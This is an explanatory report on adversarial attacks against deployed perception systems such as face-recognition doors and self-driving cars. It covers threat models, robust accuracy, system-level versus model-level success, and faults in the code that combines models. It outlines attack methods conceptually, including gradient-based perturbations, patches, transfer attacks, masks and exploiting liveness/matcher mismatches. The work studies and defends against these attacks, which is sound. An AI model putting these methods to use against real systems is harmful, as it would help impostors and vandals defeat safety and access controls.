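# Attacks on standalone models and the security of deployed perception systems

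## Models, perception systems and threat models

A perception system uses readings from cameras and other sensors to make a decision, such as whether to unlock a door for the person standing at it or whether to brake for a road sign. Many of these systems use a machine-learning model to recognise the person or object. Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can make a deep neural network mislabel an image by changing it in ways that people barely notice. A large field, adversarial machine learning, now studies such attacks and the defences against them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) notes that most of this research examines models in isolation. A deployed model works alongside sensors, other models, ordinary code, stored records and often a person who can intervene. The next component may stop the model's errors from having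 any further effect, and an attacker may succeed without causing the model to make an error.

Stop signs give a simple example of the gap between fooling a model and fooling the system that uses it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from an object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in an image. Averaged over distance, the detector missed the sign 71.2% of the time, though much of that figure comes from long range, where it also missed an ordinary stop sign. A simulated car with the same detection rates drove towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and stopped every time.

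### Adversarial examples and the standard test

Definitions of the field's central term, "adversarial example", differ. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The NIST definition implies that there is an original to modify, so it fits a photograph with altered pixels better than a man in a silicone mask, whose bare face the camera never recorded. The broad definition is more useful for deployed systems, and this report uses it from here on, whether or not the change is small.

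The usual laboratory test does start from an original. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, y its correct label, f the model, and δ the change that the attacker adds to the pixels. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The condition on the right is the perturbation bound. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and the radius ε is the maximum size allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, so if values run from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed, regardless of how much each one changed. A small black sticker changes a few values by a large amount,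 so it is a small change under ℓ0 but a large one under ℓ∞.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction given by the gradient's signs. Projected gradient descent, when used to raise the loss, takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the bound after each one if needed.

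Repeating this over a test set gives the field's standard score. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change found within the perturbation bound. An equivalent description starts from distance: for each image, find the smallest δ that produces a wrong label, and robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which that smallest change is larger than ε. (An image that the model gets wrong from the start has distance zero.)

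*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so evaluators approximate it with the best attack they have. A weak attack produces too high a score, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the real value. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee for a portion of the test images, which gives a lower limit.

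The score measures something that ordinary testing cannot. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. But the result applies to one model, one collection of images, one bound and one attack method. It doesn't show whether anyone outside the laboratory could make the change δ, or what happens after the model produces the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm bound does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, but they think a model that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. That seems right when the realistic attacker can do at least as much as the attacker assumed in the test, but someone putting tape on a road sign cannot set individual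 pixels.

Attacks on physical objects need a modified problem, because the attacker prints one pattern and the camera then records it from many distances and angles and in changing light. A common method, expectation over transformation, replaces the single loss with an average over a range of such conditions t:

maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

The constraint on the attacker usually changes too. In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels inside a fixed region, such as the face of a sign, by any amount, but may not change any pixels outside it.

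### What a threat model specifies

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a claim of security applies only to attackers who fit that description. Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what result would prove the defence wrong. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, likewise has to choose which attacker to imitate.

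Attack goals are often defined by the label the system outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a particular one. For example, a person avoiding a watch list can be mistaken for anyone else or go unrecognized, but an impostor must match a specific account holder. For object detectors, the usual distinction is between hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object that is not there. Vassilev and colleagues classify goals more broadly by the property under attack: integrity (the system gives wrong outputs), availability (other people cannot use it) and privacy (information leaks out). Making an entrance gate reject every employee would be an attack on availability, even if no impostor got in.

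However, a labelling error can be a poor measure of whether an attacker has achieved their goal. Gilmer and colleagues assume in their analysis that the attacker succeeds by causing such an error. They add that if the attacker could achieve the same goal more easily without one, games about adversarial examples may leave out something important about the system's security.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, with full knowledge of its internals, to black-box access, with none. Vassilev and colleagues place gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. A black-box attacker may still be able to send the model inputs and observe the outputs. Some interfaces return confidence scores, from which the attacker can estimate the gradient. Others return only the final label, so the attacker has to search along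 the boundary between two labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is manageable against a cloud service but difficult against a door that locks after a few failed attempts. A bystander gets no labels from a car on the road and can only watch whether it brakes.

A transfer attack does not require querying the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, builds the adversarial example on it with white-box methods, and then uses the example against a target they cannot inspect. This works often enough to be useful because models trained for the same task tend to divide up their inputs in similar ways. Success depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the substitute is.

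Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep small secrets that are easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. An encryption key qualifies, but a face does not, because its owner cannot change it and it is visible in public. A model's parameters may not qualify once every car sold contains a copy.

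An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can access or control. Vassilev and colleagues name six kinds, including control of the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives after deployment. Attacks on perception systems mostly use control of these inputs, but how freely the attacker can choose them varies widely. Gilmer and colleagues describe a scale that runs from changes no human could detect, through inputs that only have to avoid arousing suspicion, to inputs with no restrictions.

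The NIST taxonomy also limits its scope to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional cybersecurity. This division makes sense for a taxonomy, but attackers can use either kind of attack, and someone who can overwrite a stored record may not need an adversarial example.

### Two pipelines

Face recognition for access control starts with a camera and software that finds the face in the picture and crops it to a standard position. A liveness check then estimates whether a real person is present. This check is mainly meant to detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera something other than a live face, such as a photograph or a mask. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the system.

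Next, a neural network converts the face into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The network is trained so that pictures of the same person give nearby embeddings and pictures of different people give distant ones. The system then computes a similarity score between this embedding and the template, the stored numerical record of an enrolled person's face, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold sets the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as the same person. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more rightful users.

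The number of templates also matters. A phone compares its user with one template, while a gate that doesn't use cards may compare each person with every employee's template. With a false match rate of one in a million and 10,000 templates, a stranger has about a 1% chance of matching at least one, if the comparisons are independent.

After the comparison, ordinary code combines the match result with other facts, such as whether the account is active, and decides whether to open the door. A refusal usually leads to a fallback, such as a PIN, a document check, a guard or a call to a help desk. The fallback exists because legitimate users sometimes fail the check, but attackers can try it too.

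In a self-driving car, the pipeline starts with sensors, usually cameras, and in many designs also radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detection turns each frame of data into a list of objects with positions, labels and confidence scores. Tracking matches new detections to known objects across frames and determines when to add or remove an object. It commonly adds an object only after several detections and keeps it through a few missed frames. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning uses these predictions to choose a path and speed that comply with traffic rules, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

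This outline describes a modular design. Some developers instead train one network to do the work of several stages, so their cars may have no separate tracker for an attack to overcome.

### Model-level and system-level success

An attack succeeds at the model level when the attacked model gives a wrong output, which researchers usually count per image or video frame. It succeeds at the system level when the whole system does what the attacker wanted, such as running a stop sign or admitting an impostor. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on autonomous driving, similarly distinguishes component-level evaluation, which looks only at the attacked component with metrics such as detection rate, from system-level evaluation, which looks at how the vehicle drives. Of the 63 works surveyed, 90.5% included component-level evaluation and 25.4% included some form of system-level evaluation.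 According to the survey, component-level evaluation is more common because it needs neither a vehicle nor a simulator.

A system-level test for driving generally has to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. When a car brakes, the sign ahead grows more slowly in the following frames and the detector gets more chances to find it. Running recorded video through a detector does not capture this effect. Wang and colleagues add that the test must represent the vehicle's physical limits, especially braking distance, and the scene, including the speed limit and where the sign stands relative to the lane.

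Model-level rates do not convert into system-level rates by any fixed rule, as some invented numbers for a face recognition door make clear. Suppose a mask passes the liveness check in half of all attempts and, once past it, matches the victim's template in one attempt out of five. A single attempt gets through one time in ten, less often than the mask beats either model. Ten attempts, if their outcomes were independent, would succeed at least once with a probability of about 65%. If the door locks after three failures, the figure is about 27%. The lock is a few lines of ordinary code and has no effect on either model's robust accuracy. (Independence is generous to the attacker here, since a mask that reflects light wrongly will probably do so every time.)

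The work factor of an attack is the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed. Evtimov and colleagues take the idea from Saltzer and Schroeder, who in 1975 set out principles for protecting information in computers. The defender compares the work factor with the resources the attacker has and with what the attacker stands to gain. For example, a six-digit PIN has a million possible values. Someone who enters one every five seconds at a keypad needs about 58 days to try them all, but a program that tests a million per second against a stolen file needs only one second. The same PIN therefore gives fair protection at the keypad and none in the file. Evtimov and colleagues want designers of machine-learning systems to look for measures like the keypad, where a small effort by the defender forces the attacker to make a disproportionately large one.

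In the example of the mask, if preparation costs F, each attempt costs c and each succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of getting in is F + c/p, if the number of attempts is unlimited. A better model lowers p, and a guard beside the door raises c because an attempt may end in arrest. F is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on the attacker's skill and on what others have already done. After someone publishes a working method, the next attacker spends much less on preparation.

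## The attacker that robustness benchmarks assume

An attacker with limited resources will look for the easiest way to reach the goal, which often isn't to compute a pattern that fools a neural network. Gilmer and colleagues criticised most research on defences for overlooking this. They looked at well over fifty papers that propose ways to resist small perturbations, and nearly all of them assume the same attacker. This attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it within a perturbation bound, and wins if the model then mislabels it. Many of the papers present this work as a contribution to security.

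Gilmer and colleagues argue that a claim about security needs at least one real system that somebody has a reason to attack, and that the rules of the test should match what that attacker can do. So they list the kinds of input that real attackers can submit and look for a case that fits the standard rules. In each case they also ask whether a motivated attacker would bother with a perturbation at all. If no case fits, robust accuracy may still be worth measuring, but a higher score doesn't show that any system has become safer.

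### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces" by whether the attacker chooses the starting input or is given one, and by what must stay true of the input after the attacker changes it.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
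| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a person like a genuine input | A banned person in disguise, passing face recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that must still advertise, malware that must still run |
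| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The boxing match shows how much a real attacker can differ from the standard one. The pirate has to start from the broadcast, because that is what the audience wants to watch. But the audience also wants the pirate to succeed, and will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. People already evade copyright filters in these ways. A limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value would rule all of them out.

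In the example of the banned person, the guards make sure faces are visible and watch for odd behaviour, but they don't know everyone on the list. Any member of a banned group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a real face. The defender never sees the face without the disguise, so there is no original to measure a perturbation against.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attack that requires indistinguishable perturbations. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it makes an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery, but they would still make a visible change if an invisible one failed. Concealment is therefore a matter of degree and rarely a condition of success. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing case may still turn up, but even then a norm would be a poor measure of whether a change is noticeable. Shifting a photograph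 sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet for most images it is a large change in every norm the field uses. Two pictures can also be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original when one looks nearly identical to it and the other is plainly spoiled.

### The sign, the checkpoint and the licence plate

Defence papers sometimes mention real situations, most often an altered stop sign. But someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction does not have to keep the alteration small. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so designers already have to build cars that can handle a junction with a missing sign. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a detector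 is worth having if it resists tiny changes but misses more ordinary signs.

A patient attacker does have some reason to be subtle. A fallen sign also misleads human drivers, and somebody will probably report it, whereas a pattern that only machines misread could stay up for weeks. But that is a reason to make the pattern look like graffiti or wear, which can involve large changes to many pixels.

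The standard rules don't fit an attack on a face recognition checkpoint, whether or not a guard also compares faces. The attacker has to pass as a particular person who is allowed in. Defence papers cite an attack that uses specially printed eyeglass frames to fool the model. But the system may show a guard the stored picture of the person it has matched, and the glasses don't make the wearer look like that person. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker with a choice to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the model and the guard. If the guard doesn't compare faces, the attacker only has to look unremarkable to the guard.

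A driver who alters a licence plate to avoid camera fines has a better reason for subtlety, because the police may stop the car for something else and look at the plate. However, a person can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who receives a fine by mistake can challenge it, so a misread plate may only lead to a human review. A spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud works against both the reviewer and the software. If the operator never reviews its photographs, fooling the software is enough, but testing the plate reader alone cannot show whether the operator reviews them.

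### The test set attack

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate on such inputs is e and the inputs are independent, this takes 1/e tries on average. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, because all had reported errors on clean test images. Many of the defences also raised the error rate, which made the attack easier than against the undefended model.

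In recent figures, defended models are still less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared undefended models with 186 defended ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with a fixed set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best undefended model labels 99.5% correctly. The defended model therefore mislabels about one clean image in 16, compared with about one in 200 for the undefended model.

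Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points under this bound. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it was 8.5 points under a bound of 4/255.

Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something like a test set attack for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, had posted pictures of other things that the app classified as hot dogs, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. These users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning.

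The attack suits someone who can try many inputs and doesn't care which one succeeds. A vandal targeting one junction gets few attempts, as does an impostor with one face and one account to break into. A banned group that needs to get only one of its members past the cameras gets more. So a loss of clean accuracy helps some attackers much more than others, and a benchmark's clean error rate is a poor guide to how likely an attacker limited to one input is to succeed.

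In separate work, Gilmer and other colleagues proved that, on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, a model's ordinary error rate limits its robustness under the ℓ2 norm. An attacker could reliably find mistakes on that dataset even when the model erred on fewer than one input in 100 million. Nobody had shown that the same limit holds for photographs. If it did, a defence could raise ℓ2 robustness only by reducing the model's ordinary error rate, and most of the image defences in the survey had failed to do that.

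### Leaving the perturbation bound

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks outside the bound. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a defence by Madry and colleagues that had survived many attempts to break it under the usual rules. The defence uses adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. It was meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a close variant that still labelled 93.2% of the digits correctly under a white-box attack of that size.

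In their own test, Gilmer and colleagues required only that a person could still read the original digit. They marked every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke as foreground and let the attacker change the rest freely. The defence scored 0%. They then drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the model's parameters or training data. This attack needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

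The defence had never claimed to resist such changes. Carlini and colleagues would call this a useful finding but not a break, a word they reserve for attacks within a defence's stated threat model. The size of the changes matters for security because it means that training against a somewhat larger ε is unlikely to help. The altered images are so far from the originals that a perturbation bound large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits.

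How much damage six queries can do depends on the rest of the system. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a social media site that uses a model to screen for prohibited images and might ban a user after the first one it catches. That rule would hinder an attacker who needs an established account much more than one who can open new accounts freely.

### The case for testing the model alone

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, who had helped start research on adversarial examples, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage of the paper. His co-authors held that a model that errs over a larger volume of the possible inputs should only be easier to attack, so a defence that raises test error should count as making the system less secure. Goodfellow argued that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat reliably, and whether several models share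 them.

His example is the fast gradient sign method. For a given image and step size, it produces only one altered image, so the set of inputs it can reach has zero volume. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify that image. An attacker with no method finds mistakes at roughly the ordinary error rate, while an attacker using this one gets a mistake almost every time and may be able to reuse it on another model. A defence that stops the method from working could be worth some extra ordinary errors.

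How many depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that a share q of all inputs comes from attackers who stay within the perturbation bound. Let g be the accuracy that a defence loses on ordinary inputs and r the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, the defence pays when

q × r > (1 − q) × g, or equivalently q > g / (g + r)

Goodfellow applied this kind of comparison to a defence that he, Kannan and colleagues had proposed for ImageNet. Their method, adversarial logit pairing, trains a model to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked version. Under a bound of 16/255, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy, against 0.7% for ordinary training, with clean accuracy falling to 72%. In the published plot, the break-even point was 7.1%, so the defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least that often and used that type of attack.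 Given the 27.2-point gain in robust accuracy, this break-even point implies a loss of about two points on clean images.

The gain did not last. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released models four months later within the same bound. Kannan and colleagues had used attacks of at most 10 steps, while Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 1,000, and accuracy dropped to 0.6%. At that level r is roughly zero and no share of attackers justifies the defence. (Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released.)

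Bunzel's averages allow a newer estimate. On the ImageNet part of the leaderboard, the defended models are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than undefended models of the same architecture, and their robust accuracy averages 46.7%. If the undefended models misclassify every attacked image, the break-even share of attacked images is about 15%. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound, it is about 12%. A spam filter may well receive attacks that often, but it seems very unlikely that attackers have altered 15% of the road signs a car passes.

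But some errors do more harm than others. If a successful attack does 100 times the damage of an ordinary mistake, r is weighted by 100 and the ImageNet figure falls to about 0.2%, or one input in 550. That ratio is plausible for a door, where letting in an impostor is usually much worse than turning away an employee who can try again. It is less plausible for a car, because missing a stop sign by accident can kill someone just as easily as missing one because of an attack. Carlini and colleagues similarly think any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very unlikely and errors on attacked inputs are not especially harmful.

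They also argue that worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker, because it can find rare failures that random trials would miss and measure progress towards human perception. Models can match or beat people on ordinary images, but small perturbations often reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing, which suggests that models recognise things in a fundamentally different way from people. The example of the knocked-over stop sign is not relevant to either reason. Gilmer and colleagues agree that such work has value, but they would like researchers to present it as a contribution to machine learning and drop the security claims.

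A fixed bound also lets different laboratories compare their results and check one another's claims. Engstrom and colleagues could refute the figure for adversarial logit pairing within months because the claim specified exactly which changes the model should withstand. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on attacks has shifted towards large language models, where there is no such bound. Almost any text may count as an attack, and success can mean getting the model to write something "harmful", so researchers need people or other models to judge the outputs and struggle to compare defences. Rando and colleagues regard robustness within a norm bound as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

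The comparisons are less dependable than this suggests. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported. They also say that Goodfellow and his early co-authors intended small perturbations as an easy practice problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. When Gilmer and colleagues wrote, the best solutions had come from training on the benchmark's own measure and did not seem to help against other kinds of change.

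### Which criticisms hold

A system must be robust to small perturbations if the attacker can set every pixel, as the boxing pirate can by uploading a file, but not always if the attacker is standing in front of a camera. Even for uploads, a good robustness score rules out only one kind of attack. The MNIST defence resisted small perturbations, but an attacker could still defeat it by drawing a line across the image.

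High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a deployed system is secure, and the central criticism holds. Anyone who accepts lower clean accuracy in exchange for security also needs to estimate how often attacks will occur and how much harm the successful ones will do. Carlini and colleagues similarly say in their checklist for evaluating defences that, if the purpose is security, the threat model should describe some realistic attacker.

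The rule that we should assume extra test errors make a system less secure is too strong. As Goodfellow's example shows, a rare error that an attacker can produce on demand may be more dangerous than a common one that nobody can predict. The lack of an example of an attacker who must go undetected is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it comes from five researchers thinking through scenarios. Some of these scenarios involve attacks that people have carried out, such as image spam and the evasion of copyright filters, but the researchers called their examples sketches and did not expect the list to be exhaustive.

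### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard is still the most widely adopted framework in the area, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which proposes a more controlled way to compare fast training methods. All four parts of RobustBench that Bunzel analysed limit the attacker by a norm, and the newest model listed dates from 2024. New methods often keep the same rules. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates robustness with a combination of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes an attacker with white-box access and a norm bound.

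Research on attacks has gone further, towards "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which may change the colours or textures in a picture by any amount as long as the picture keeps its original meaning. Realism is sometimes the motive, but *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes the shift to better defences, which have made small perturbations less reliable at fooling models, especially in transfer attacks.

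*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses human judgement to evaluate these attacks. In online studies, 346 participants rated real and attacked images by how modified they looked. The studies tested three attacks that alter colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. All six failed to produce images that people took for unmodified.

The benchmark defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an image that looks about as unmodified as real images do and that people still give its original label. Raters judge the image without seeing the original, so the test is closer to the non-suspicious input of Gilmer and colleagues than to an indistinguishable perturbation. The definition still requires a starting image that the model labelled correctly. Fazlija and colleagues include this condition partly to stop attackers from claiming success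 with an unchanged image that the model already mislabels, which rules out the test set attack. The boxing pirate's stream would also fail because it is visibly cropped, even though its audience would still watch it.

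## How models and ordinary code interact in a deployed product

A model's output usually passes through more software, including other models, before it reaches a lock or a brake. Evtimov and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft Research, got an unusually close look at how such parts fit together. They had full access to a machine-learning product with millions of users, including its code and its models' parameters, and they developed attacks against it.

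The paper doesn't name the product or report attack rates. It presents its findings as lessons and describes frequency with words such as "often" and "seldom" rather than numbers. It is therefore good evidence that certain faults occurred in at least one large product, but not of how common they are elsewhere or how much any remedy helps.

### Faults between the models

Vulnerabilities in the product often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Evtimov and colleagues point out that more accurate models do not remove such faults. They give few details of the code, but a hypothetical face recognition door shows how such a fault could arise. Suppose the liveness check examines the largest face in the picture, while the matcher looks for the face that best fits a template. An attacker stands close to the camera and holds up a small photograph of an employee.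 The liveness check reports a live person, the matcher finds the employee, and the door opens. Neither model has made a mistake, so measuring their accuracy would not reveal the fault. The repair is a line of code requiring both results to refer to the same face.

In another invented design, each model gives a score from 0 to 1, and the door opens if the average is at least 0.7. A photograph of an employee might score 0.98 for the match and 0.45 for liveness. The low liveness score should have ended the attempt, but the high match score raises the average to 0.715, so the door opens. A better matcher could make this worse by giving the photograph a higher score.

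Models also process one another's outputs. If an early model fails to stop an invalid input, later models have to process something outside the range they work on. Evtimov and colleagues say that when an attacker has designed the input, the full system is compromised. A face recognition network, for instance, will produce an embedding for any picture, even one of a brick wall. Developers normally choose the match threshold by comparing pictures of real faces, so the false match rate doesn't measure how often some other pattern would match a template.

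Invalid inputs can help an attacker even when the system rejects them. They make later models and code behave in undefined ways, which exposes information about the system. An unusual delay or a different error message might reveal which stage rejected the input, so the attacker knows what to change next.

### Stored outputs and slow repairs

Engineers usually fix vulnerable software by releasing an update, but this was harder in the product because other parts of the system depended on particular models' outputs. Some code worked only if those outputs followed a certain distribution, and engineers couldn't adapt it until a new model had produced enough data. Systems that used stored outputs had to keep the old model running alongside the new one in the meantime. Evtimov and colleagues report that exploitable vulnerabilities often persisted for long periods as a result.

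Face templates would cause the same difficulty, since embeddings from two networks are not generally comparable. A company that kept its enrolment photographs can run the new network on all of them overnight. If it deleted them to protect privacy, every employee has to be photographed again. When 95% of 10,000 employees have done so, the old network still decides for the other 500, and an attacker who knows its weakness needs to find only one of them.

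Evtimov and colleagues suggest leaving the main model as it is and adding separate defences that engineers can replace quickly. In their experience, this scaled and adapted better than making the model itself robust. But they also describe defending against each new kind of input as whack-a-mole, because attackers adapt. Each added defence also produces another output for ordinary code to combine with the rest.

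### How often products combine models

Outsiders can't inspect the Microsoft product, but they can read open-source software. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,928 projects and examined 26 applications closely. Twenty-three of the 26 contained several models, but in most of them the models were alternatives for the same task or did unrelated jobs. In seven applications, one model's output became another's input, and two applications merged the results of several models. One of the seven was a home robot in which one model detects obstacles and a second uses its output to steer. Sens and colleagues also cite a perception system for self-driving cars with up to 28 interacting models, guarded by hand-written rules.

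A study of 2,928 projects found no systematic method for connecting models, only ad hoc code. Developers also did not test that code much. Only a third of the projects had any unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and in those projects the tests directly called a median of 6% of the functions.

Studies disagree on how often software processes a model's output before using it. *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 open-source products and found that 21 used raw predictions. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examined 173 projects with high-risk uses. Models made automated decisions in 45 of them, and 40 of those 45 processed the outputs first. The difference probably reflects what the software does with predictions. In 23 of the 30 products in the 2023 study, the software only displayed a prediction and left the decision to a person.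 The few that acted automatically were more likely to process the output further.

None of these studies attacked the software, and open-source projects tend to be smaller and simpler than commercial products. The studies make it plausible that faults like the ones at Microsoft exist elsewhere, particularly where one model's output is another's input, but they don't count such faults.

### Barriers an attacker has to pass

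The same complexity gives defenders more places to stop an attack. Ordinary software checks its inputs. For example, a website removes certain characters from a form before they reach a database that might execute them as commands. Similarly, a car's vision software should ignore a stop sign printed on a poster, and a voice assistant should reject a recording.

It is hard to decide which inputs are invalid. Database commands follow a fixed grammar, but a printed stop sign looks much like a real one, and the large labelled photo datasets do not distinguish the two. For speech, Evtimov and colleagues compare a benchmark for detecting spoofed recordings, which has 18,000 utterances, with one for recognising words, which has over 65,000. They find that methods for keeping out invalid inputs are less robust and more improvised than the models they protect.

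An input check that uses machine learning is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such examples, using attacks that took the detectors into account. Evtimov and colleagues nevertheless consider it an open question whether one physical object can fool both a check and the model it protects.

A system can use lockout, refusing further attempts after several failures, without recognising an attack. The team's attacks seldom succeeded the first time, even though the team knew every component. It therefore recommends that a system stop processing inputs and returning answers after several wrong inputs. For cloud services, the team points to a proposal by Chen, Carlini and Wagner to detect and block the series of similar queries that an attacker needs to estimate a gradient.

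But attackers who can buy the same device, or build a good substitute for its models, can test inputs on their own copy and present only the finished one to the real system. If a lockout counts failures per account, an attacker with a list of a thousand accounts can also try each one once without triggering the lockout. A car can't use a lockout at all, because it has to keep processing road signs after a failure.

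Lockout can also keep out honest users. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 people a day, wrongly rejects a rightful user in 5% of attempts and locks after three failures. If the failures were independent, about one person a day would be locked out. The true number would be higher, because someone the system rejects in poor light will probably fail again a few seconds later. An attacker who wants to keep a particular employee out can also fail three times on purpose.

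The choice of sensor also affects how much effort an attack takes. Someone who can send a file to a cloud service can freely replace the whole image. Projecting a false object in front of a camera requires a specific arrangement or expensive equipment, and a printed adversarial pattern requires knowledge of the model. Objects that mislead depth sensors exist, but Evtimov and colleagues describe them as more conspicuous and harder to make. They expect combining unrelated sensing modes to make attacks harder still, though they give no measurements.

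The benefit of a second sensor depends on the rule that combines the sensors' reports. If a car brakes only when the camera and the lidar both report an obstacle, an attacker who wants to hide the obstacle has to fool just one of them. If the car brakes when either one reports an obstacle, the attacker has to fool both to hide it, but can stop the car with one false report. No rule of this kind makes it harder both to hide an obstacle and to fake one, so a designer has to decide which error is worse.

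Video offers a further warning sign. In the team's experiments, the effect of physical adversarial examples was unstable over time: the model's output came close to the attacker's goal in some frames and was far from it in others. Evtimov and colleagues propose treating such disagreement as a possible sign of an attack in progress. (Trackers in cars already combine frames, although for a different purpose.)

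Disagreement between frames is a weak signal by itself, because detectors also sometimes miss ordinary signs. An alarm sensitive enough to catch every unstable attack would go off for many harmless objects, and the system would still need a safe response to the alarm. Attackers can also design the pattern with expectation over transformation, which should reduce the disagreement, and a realistic mask may produce little.

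### Three checks against one input

The value of several barriers depends on whether they fail together. Take three checks and a kind of attack that passes each of them with probability 0.2. If the outcomes are independent, the attack passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or once in 125 attempts. If any input that fools one check fools the other two as well, the probability stays at 0.2, or once in five. Someone who tests each check separately will measure 0.2 three times in both cases. The correct calculation is:

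P(all pass) = P(A passes) × P(B passes, given A) × P(C passes, given A and B)

A tester can estimate the later terms only by trying the inputs that got past the first check on the others. Even a small overlap between the checks can considerably raise the probability that an input passes all three. Suppose that the three checks all give the same answer in a tenth of attempts and are independent in the rest. The probability is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.027, more than three times the 0.008 for fully independent checks.

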